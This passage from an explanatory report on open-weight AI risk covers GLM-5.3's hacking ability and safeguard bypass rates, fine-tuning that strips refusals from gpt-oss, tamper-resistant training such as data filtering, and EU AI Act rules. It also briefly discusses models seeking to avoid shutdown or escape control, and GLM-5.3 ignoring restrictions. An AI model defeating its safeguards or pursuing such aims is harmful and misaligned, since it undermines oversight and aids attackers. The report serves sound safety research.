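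Z.ai wrote on GLM-5.3's model card, the page that accompanies the download, that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. But according to Axios, Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on practice hacking tasks to make it better at finding flaws. The company could have intervened during training by leaving out some of those tasks.

The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added a system that screened risky requests, another that monitored the model's work, and further training that taught the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training come with the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them. These protections therefore made much more difference to Z.ai's own hosted service than to copies on other people's machines.

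Sources disagree about when the delay ended. Some say the weights were released on 25 August, but KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), published on 29 August, reported that they had been on Hugging Face since the 28th. The 28th is more likely because it is exactly two weeks after the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 August | Z.ai trained the model, partly on hacking tasks | Change the training, test along the way or stop |
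| 14 August | Z.ai announced the model and admitted selected partners | Vet users, log their requests, correct or withdraw the model |
| 14–28 August | Z.ai tested and strengthened the safeguards | All of that, or cancel the release |
| 28 August | Z.ai published the weights | Monitor customers of hosted copies; review the largest hosts under the licence |
| Early September | Other people had published at least 40 modified copies | Delete copies from websites, though not from private computers |

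Of those 40 copies, three were fine-tuned and 37 were compressed. People mostly compress models to fit them on cheaper hardware. KIberblick gave the minimum size as 217 gigabytes and still called the hardware barrier brutal. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so a copy of that size uses an average of 2.3 bits per parameter (217 × 8 / 753) and could fit on a single Nvidia B300 chip. Such heavy compression usually makes a model somewhat worse, but it lets many more people run it, including some whom Z.ai would never have accepted as partners.

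Axios noted that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Concordia AI nevertheless welcomed the delay as a sign that Chinese risk management for open weights was becoming more sophisticated.

The Chinese government proposed its own export controls in October. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Such a rule might stop Z.ai from publishing a future model, but GLM-5.3 had already been available abroad for almost two months.

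### How good GLM-5.3 is at hacking

Security researchers distinguish between finding a flaw and writing an *exploit*, a working attack that makes use of the flaw. Z.ai's model card compares GLM-5.3 with other models on both:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, developing exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
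| ExploitGym, exploits completed within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

By these figures, GLM-5.3 finds flaws about as well as the best public closed models of that summer. It is much worse than those models at turning flaws into attacks, but more than twice as good as GLM-5.2. On 30 October, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute similarly found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

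CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking in an assessment published on 17 September. On 29 September, Anthropic published a more alarming account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview produced 56. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the difference could easily be chance.

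AISI had declined to predict how soon open models would match closed models' April jump in hacking ability. On Anthropic's browser test, Z.ai did so in less than five months. By then, newer closed models were ahead again, as the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show.

Fasano and colleagues also found that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, but accepted that it could help defenders too.

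Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor and Hugging Face had publicly turned from American models to a Chinese one two months earlier. Anthropic also chose which techniques to test, and it may have known some of them well enough to train Claude against them. The comparison also leaves out the drawbacks of strict safeguards, which Hugging Face's investigators encountered when closed models refused to read their logs.

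CAISI has no products to sell, although it is part of a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival. It agreed with Anthropic about GLM-5.3's rank among open models, but its July assessment of GLM-5.2 was slightly more favourable on safeguards. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, described GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against prompts designed to trick it. But it added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Anthropic's bypass rates are therefore most relevant to criminals who use a copy hosted by someone else.

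The security company Irregular tested the official GLM-5.3 download with 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3's weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) added that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

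Irregular also gave a reason to distrust some scores for finding flaws. It had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model's answer drew partly on code it had memorised during training. A model that has memorised the original program can spot a planted change by comparison, which wouldn't help it find an unknown flaw. Closed models do this too, so the problem affects their scores as well.

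In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out memorised code after Irregular had explicitly told it not to. Pogorelec quoted Irregular's advice that organisations should check how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it more access. This matters especially to defenders, because they would give the model access to their own systems.

### The case that open models help defenders

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it argued that an open world "must also have an open shield". Small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software rarely have access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted models, but they can use an open-weight model, often for less money. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) estimated that GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as its closed rivals. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan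 code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that Z.ai, two Chinese universities and several security companies had found 2,436 verified flaws this way in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and two weeks is very little time for that. Anthropic gave its partners a much longer head start with Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable open weights appeared.

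An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and one scan with GLM-5.3 has a 90% chance of finding each of them, independently of the others. Maintainers who run one scan will find all 20 flaws only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and on average they will miss two. An attacker who runs a separate scan has a 90% chance of finding each flaw the maintainers missed, and may need only one.

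Two scans with the same model will tend to find many of the same flaws, but not all of them. Maintainers who scan first and make repairs therefore leave the attacker fewer flaws to exploit. Defenders do better if they scan first, scan more often or have a stronger model than the attacker. Simultaneous open release gives both sides the same model on the same day, so it helps defenders less than a head start followed by open release would.

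GLM-5.3's uneven skills may also favour defenders. The model is best at finding flaws, and defenders mainly need to find and repair them, while attackers also have to write a working exploit. But the model improved most at writing exploits, so this advantage may not last long.

### Speed of repair and speed of attack

Security fixes can help attackers. When developers of an open-source program publish a fix, anyone can read it and work out what was wrong, and users remain vulnerable until the new version reaches them. Security researchers call this interval the *patch gap*. In the past, few attackers could exploit it because doing so took a lot of time and expertise.

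In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser in an offline environment, using only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack would have let an attacker read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

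No provider's safeguards stopped the experiment, not even those of Z.ai's own service, so in this case a hosted copy of the model gave no more protection than a private one. Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise, but their requests were otherwise the same as those a real attacker would have made.

Users are exposed for roughly the time it takes them to get the fix minus the time an attacker needs to build an exploit. In the table below, the 30-day attack time is an invented figure for a skilled person working without AI. The other two attack times are the time limit and the fastest attempt in the Firefox experiment.

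| Time until users have the repair | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | No danger | No danger | Half a day |
| 7 days | No danger | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 90 days | 60 days | 88 days | 89.5 days |

Exposure has grown most, in relative terms, for users of software that gets repairs every week or so. They were safe from slow attackers and are now exposed for most of the week. Users of equipment that gets repairs every few months, such as an old control system at a water company, were already exposed most of the time, but more people now have the ability to attack them.

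Firefox and Chrome now get weekly updates. At $1,000 a version, an attacker could in theory have a working exploit for every Firefox release for about $52,000 a year. That excludes the cost of preparing the attack, and Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox altogether. Their attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. They reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the 27 October version. The fix should make future attacks of this kind harder, and it is also an example of an open model helping defenders.

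Similar attacks on Chrome using the same open model failed, although Ament and colleagues spent about as much on them. They warned that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed, and recommended that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, shorten the time between test versions and general release, and avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

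Keeping source code secret would not solve the problem for long. Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can work out repairs from compiled Windows programs, without the source code. Ament and colleagues had not tested whether open-weight models could do this, and they made no claim about whether such models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### What is known about misuse

In August, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. This is a recorded misuse of open software, but it is weaker evidence about open weights than it may appear, because agent software can also run on closed models.

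Closed models have a longer public record of misuse than open ones. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies who used Claude to break into networks. It could do so because it sees what its customers ask for, and it can also ban them. No company receives the logs when someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private server. Investigators usually have only what the attacker left behind, and Hugging Face could not tell at first which model the attacker had used in its break-in. The shortage of recorded cases involving open models is therefore poor evidence that criminals are not using them.

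Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that open models are valuable to criminals because they can be used privately. He pointed out that most of the criminal economy needs help with many ordinary tasks, such as getting into a network, staying there and moving on to other machines, rather than with any one difficult task. With a private model, one person could supervise a team of agents doing all of this, and no provider would be watching. If Saxe is right, it matters less that GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models at writing difficult exploits, because many victims have ordinary weaknesses that attackers can use without such exploits.

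His argument doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall either, because defenders can also hand routine work to a privately run model, as Hugging Face did. The outcome will probably differ a lot between victims. A large technology company can scan its code, watch its network all day and install fixes within hours. A small hospital may be able to get the same open model for free but have no suitable hardware and nobody to run it.

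### Why biology may be different

The case for open models in security depends on defenders being able to fix flaws quickly. A developer can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers within days, and Mozilla now releases a new version of Firefox every week. People can't be protected from a new virus that quickly. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and even with an unusually fast effort, the first large vaccination campaigns in Western countries didn't begin until December.

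Attackers and defenders also benefit more equally from the same skill in software than in biology. Someone who finds a software flaw usually has a good idea of how to repair it. Someone who knows how to make a dangerous virus does not thereby know how to cure the disease, and a cure still has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. If an open model gave many people serious help with biological weapons, giving defenders the same model on the same day would do much less to offset the harm.

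Biological attackers, on the other hand, need a laboratory, materials and practical skill that is hard to learn from text, whereas a hacker with a downloaded model needs only computers and an internet connection. Companies that make DNA to order can also check what customers ask for, even after a model's weights have been released. Biological misuse of open models is therefore probably harder to carry out than hacking, but much harder to repair.

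Developers don't yet treat the dangers from biology and hacking equally. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, a danger that defenders can at least remedy quickly.

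## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance: attempts to make safeguards survive release

Once a company has published a model's weights, only protections built into the weights themselves can still work. This matters most for biological weapons and other threats that could cause harm society can't repair quickly. Since 2025, researchers have measured how dangerous an open model could become if someone deliberately retrained it, and have looked for ways to make such retraining harder. They call a model that resists this retraining *tamper-resistant*.

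### Why trained refusals don't last

A language model gains most of its knowledge during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. This second stage mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Further training can undo this change, which earlier researchers quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared to a thin wrapper around the model's abilities.

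*Unlearning* methods try to disrupt the knowledge itself after pretraining. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that the inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack these methods, even the best last only several hundred steps (updates of the weights).

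### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most developers of open models test how often the released version refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that a determined attacker will modify the model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, they examined how dangerous a skilled team could make its larger version, gpt-oss-120b.

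They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then played this attacker, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. Their training brought refusals close to zero without noticeably harming the model's other abilities. They trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking, and compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3. They also compared the biology version with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

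| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the rest; about equal on tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Worse on every test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Usually the best, by a small margin | No comparison |
| Main weakness | Worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Never completed a simulated network attack without hints |

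The hacking version mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated from its results on professional-level contest problems that it would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

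OpenAI's safety rules rate a model's biological danger as "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and retrained gpt-oss was on average no better than o3. Other open models were already nearly as good as retrained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

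The comparisons are biased in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. In biology, they compared gpt-oss with a non-public version of o3 that had no refusals. A real attacker would have to get past the public version's refusals while OpenAI monitors its use, so the comparison understates how much an attacker gains from a private copy of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that more varied training data and better tools might have produced a stronger model.

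The gpt-oss tests left out self-improvement, a third danger in OpenAI's rules, because the model was far from the High level and extra training seemed unlikely to change that. This was reasonable in 2025. A year later, Kimi K3 scored between two leading closed models on a test of how well a model can improve other models by training them, so a developer releasing a model like K3 would need to test for self-improvement.

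### When small risks add up

OpenAI relied partly on *marginal risk*, the danger gpt-oss added beyond what people could already do. Small increases in risk can accumulate, because each release changes the baseline for judging the next.

Suppose a biology test has a scale from 0 to 100, experts consider any open model above 69 too dangerous, and the best open model scores 50. Five developers then each release a model that scores 4 points more than the previous best. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the fifth model scores 70. Comparing every release with the original 50 would have revealed a 12-point increase by the third model, and an absolute limit of 69 would have prevented the fifth release.

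Wallace and colleagues warned about this problem themselves and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. DeepSeek's 2026 policy partly does this by treating models near the closed frontier more strictly.

The baseline can also depend on the least careful developer. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned removing unsafe training data, but only gpt-oss came with published tests of what hostile retraining could do. So a careful developer has to compare its model with rival models whose worst-case danger may be unknown.

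Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, noted that on one of OpenAI's biology tests the best open and closed models were within five points of the estimated human expert score. A difference of a point or two between such models is very weak evidence of whether either is safe to publish. Zhang also criticised developers for leaving their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposed that they specify an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing. Money matters, for example, because a safeguard that costs $1,000 to remove may stop a curious student but not a well-funded group.

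### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tried to stop a model from learning dangerous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all of the text and some on a filtered version.

A simple program flagged documents containing at least two entries from a list of terms related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. The strictest filter removed everything the program flagged. In the last stage of training, a milder version passed flagged documents to a small language model, which put harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

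The researchers tested the models on relatively harmless questions related to biological threats, and on one version of the test the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those other methods.

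This is still a low barrier in absolute terms, since 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues thought that obtaining the text would be the main obstacle, because the research dataset they used, with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle would stop many individuals, but one capable group could retrain the model and publish the result, and others could then use it without needing the text or the skill.

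Filtering also failed when the prompt included a passage with the missing information, because the filtered models could use it to answer. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, made using such passages much harder. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might help a novice understand and combine many passages. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had directly tested how much less useful an ignorant model with a search tool is than a knowledgeable model.

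OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. A likely reason is that many facts appear in several documents, so a model can learn them from the half that remains.

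### How much the newer methods add

Several groups have since tried to improve on filtering. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, but a developer can instead remove only the risky words within them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, in models with 1.8 billion parameters, reversing this narrower filtering took 13 times as many tokens as reversing an unlearning method.

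*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression of a subject during pretraining, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much relevant text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. If the $100 estimate for *Deep Ignorance* rose by the same factor, the attack would still cost only about $2,000, although collecting 20 times as much specialised text could be seriously difficult.

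Maiwald and colleagues studied models that process proteins instead of language. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but had little effect on their performance with other proteins. Restoring the lost performance in their largest model, which has three billion parameters, cost at most about $80 in computing. The cost rose with model size, but nobody has shown how much higher it would be for a leading open model, which can have hundreds of times as many parameters.

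Developers also have a theoretical reason to test every model, since they can't infer tamper resistance just from knowing what they left out of the training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering leaves no information in the weights about the particular harmful documents excluded. But the proof does not limit how quickly the model could learn the subject later, because the model may have learned useful background from safe text. In an experiment, rescaling some of the weights of an unfiltered model made it slower to retrain than a filtered one, without changing its answers.

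### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering withholds the knowledge from everyone who uses the model, including vaccine researchers. A developer would have to train two models to serve both the public and trusted laboratories. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the company AE Studio, Anthropic and other organisations, describes an attempt to get several versions of a model from one training run.

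Their method, GRAM, adds small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model. Each module is for one risky subject. Training works like this:

1. When the model processes general text, its general weights learn in the usual way. Sometimes the software also switches on a module at random, so that the model works well with or without it.
2. When the model processes text about viruses, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word.
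3. The virology module always learns from that text. The software often freezes the general weights, so that most of the new knowledge collects in the module.
4. After training, the developer can delete the module, and most of the knowledge goes with it.

Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A developer could publish the weights without the modules and offer the complete model to vetted users through its own service.

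Roland and colleagues measured the results with a *compute ratio*:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the tested model / the ordinary model's full training

If the tested model predicts virology text only as well as an ordinary model halfway through its training, its compute ratio for virology is 0.5. A perfect method would give a ratio of at least 1 on subjects the developer keeps and 0 on those it removes.

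In a test on children's stories, GRAM and filtering both scored 0.99 on a topic the researchers kept. On a topic they removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. The removed-topic scores stayed well above zero because a model that has read many other stories can predict much of a story on a new topic. The researchers then tested both methods on real text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, and GRAM again removed knowledge about as well as filtering. It did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject labels, which is closer to real conditions.

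GRAM continued to match filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between the complete and reduced versions widened with size. But Roland and colleagues cautioned that this was relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

Their test of hostile retraining was also much easier than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The imagined attacker had about half a million tokens to retrain on, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expected a stronger attacker to recover some of the knowledge. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could help a person do. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

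### What a developer can do now

| Protection | Best evidence | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | Useful against accidents and unskilled users | Deleting the filter |
| Refusals and unlearning | Outside tests suggest several hundred steps at best | A little further training |
| Filtering the training data | Up to 10,000 steps with 6.9 billion parameters | More training on relevant text, or information in the prompt |
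| Suppression during pretraining | More than 20 times the resistance of filtering at 1 billion parameters | More training; untested on large models |
| Removable modules | Similar to filtering up to 5 billion parameters | Probably the same attacks as filtering; tested only against a weak attacker |

Filtering pretraining data is the best-supported choice for a developer today, ideally together with a safeguard applied after pretraining. It works better for narrow scientific knowledge than for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same programming knowledge. It has to happen before or during pretraining, so a developer can't add it to a finished model shortly before release.

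Some finished models will therefore be too dangerous to publish, and developers need a rule for recognising them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026) proposes sorting models into three zones. Developers may publish a "green" model, whose risk is acceptable even after others have modified it. They should release a "yellow" model in stages or restrict access to it, for instance to vetted researchers or through a hosted service. They should suspend the release of a "red" model.

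Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't intervene after release. Under their rule, the decision also depends on how well society could cope with misuse, so a model that is too dangerous this year might be acceptable once defenders have prepared. This makes good use of the time that Toner's adaptation buffer provides. But the framework relies on an overall judgement instead of a fixed test for each factor, so a developer that wants to publish has a lot of room to decide in its own favour. Z.ai itself had already released GLM-5.3, whose safeguards often failed against simple techniques.

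Outside testing would reduce that conflict of interest. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open models safer, but called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. For open models, these tests would need to include hostile retraining, as OpenAI's tests did.

### A model with aims of its own

These methods mainly address people who misuse a model, not a model that pursues aims of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but not for *propensities* (tendencies to behave in certain ways) that need no special knowledge. In other researchers' experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. People write about deception and self-preservation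 in novels, history books and news reports, so a filter could hardly remove every example.

Missing knowledge could still limit the damage such a model did. A model with little knowledge of virology would be less able to design a virus. But an agent with internet access could look the information up, and one capable of original research might work it out. The skills most useful for escaping control are probably programming, hacking and AI research, and removing them would take away much of what makes the model valuable.

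Concordia AI and Z.ai left loss of control out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that the risk is greater with open release than with closed release. Publication probably doesn't make a model more likely to develop harmful aims, but if somebody discovers such aims later, nobody can withdraw the copies. However, open weights let outside researchers look inside a model for such aims, which some kinds of alignment research require.

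Concordia AI and Z.ai note that people can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it on common, harmless data. A hospital that fine-tuned an open model on its own medical notes could do this without noticing, and would have to repeat the developer's safety tests to find out.

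## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and what governments can still control

Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework is voluntary guidance, and no law required OpenAI to test gpt-oss as harshly as it did. In the European Union, developers also have legal duties, some of which depend on the licence they choose.

The EU's AI Act has special rules for *general-purpose* AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Olmo 3 used about eleven times that many operations, and the largest Olmicro model used just under 10²³.

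### What a free licence saves a developer

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, lists four documentation and copyright duties for developers of general-purpose models. Article 54 adds a fifth for developers based outside the EU. Developers are exempt from three of the five if they release the model under a "free and open-source licence" and publish its weights, its design and information on how to use it. The exemption does not apply if the model has *systemic risk*, which broadly means its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

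| Duty | Free and open-source licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
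| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Does not apply | Applies |

In the Act's preamble, lawmakers gave two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and the economy, and a developer that publishes the weights and design has already been fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so developers of open models still have duties on both subjects.

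The same reasoning explains why the exemption ends at systemic risk. Openness can replace some paperwork, but not a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Publishing a dangerous model also removes most later chances to intervene.

The exemption has survived the EU's recent changes to the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, so DeepSeek still has time to do this for R1.

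### Which licences count as free

Iana Kazeeva, a researcher at an Austrian software institute, criticised the Act for including a related exemption for open-source AI systems without precisely defining such systems. For models, the European Commission (2025) clarified much of what counts as open-source in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

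Under the guidelines, anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and pass on the model without paying. Developers may ask for credit or require people to share modified versions on the same terms, so both permissive and copyleft licences qualify. Developers may also verify users' identities for security, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

A model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence allows only research, forbids redistribution, limits the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Meta's limit of 700 million monthly users therefore disqualifies Llama 4. Charging for the model, even indirectly, also ends the exemption. A developer would lose the exemption by letting academics use a model for free while billing businesses, or by offering the model only on its own website and showing advertisements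 there.

The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative in two ways. It accepts a summary of the training content, whereas the Initiative wants enough information to build a similar system. It also lets developers forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular users. Some of the bans in an OpenRAIL licence might pass this test, but the Commission's guidelines also say that a licence should not restrict use except through credit and sharing terms. A court may eventually have to reconcile the two passages.

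R1 qualifies as open source under the EU's rules because DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence. It doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, however, because DeepSeek kept the training data private.

### Kimi K3 under both tests

Moonshot's licence for K3 almost certainly fails the Commission's test. Under the clause Willison quotes, large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the guidelines list separate commercial licences among the terms that disqualify a model. If Moonshot gets the revenue share it has asked for, it will also be charging for commercial use above a certain scale. Kimi K2's licence added only an attribution requirement, so K2 had a much better claim to the exemption.

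The Act applies to Moonshot even though the company is in Beijing, because uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU counts as putting it on the market there. Under the guidelines, the developer is responsible, not the site. Without the exemption, Moonshot has to prepare both sets of documentation and appoint a European representative, which at least gives the authorities someone to contact.

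The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, with the 104 billion parameters K3 uses at a time and an assumed 30 trillion training tokens, the total is

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is nearly twice the threshold, but the result depends on the assumed number of training tokens. K3 would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion, and the same number for K3 would give 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the threshold. However, the Commission also counts later training and the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. These would probably put K3 over the threshold even at 15.5 trillion tokens.

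A developer that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Moonshot could cite the British and American tests that put K3 well behind the frontier in hacking. But Fortune reported that Moonshot had told customers K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, which would weaken the argument.

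If K3 has systemic risk, its licence makes no difference to Moonshot's duties in the EU. Even if Moonshot switched to the MIT licence, it would still have to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The licence matters only for less advanced models, where an open-source licence mostly saves the developer paperwork.

### What the threshold misses

Operations are easy to count, but they are an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. By Epoch AI's figures, training Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched Grok 4, took a little over half as many operations as the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer can match a 10²⁵-operation model three years later with 3.7 × 10²³ operations.

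Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes the count even less reliable. Under the guidelines, the developer need not count the operations used to train the stronger model, so a company could obtain some of a frontier model's skills and stay far below the threshold.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk however much compute its training used, so models like K2.5 could still be covered. It can also change the compute threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but work on the criteria for systemic risk was put off. Those criteria matter more as training compute becomes less informative.

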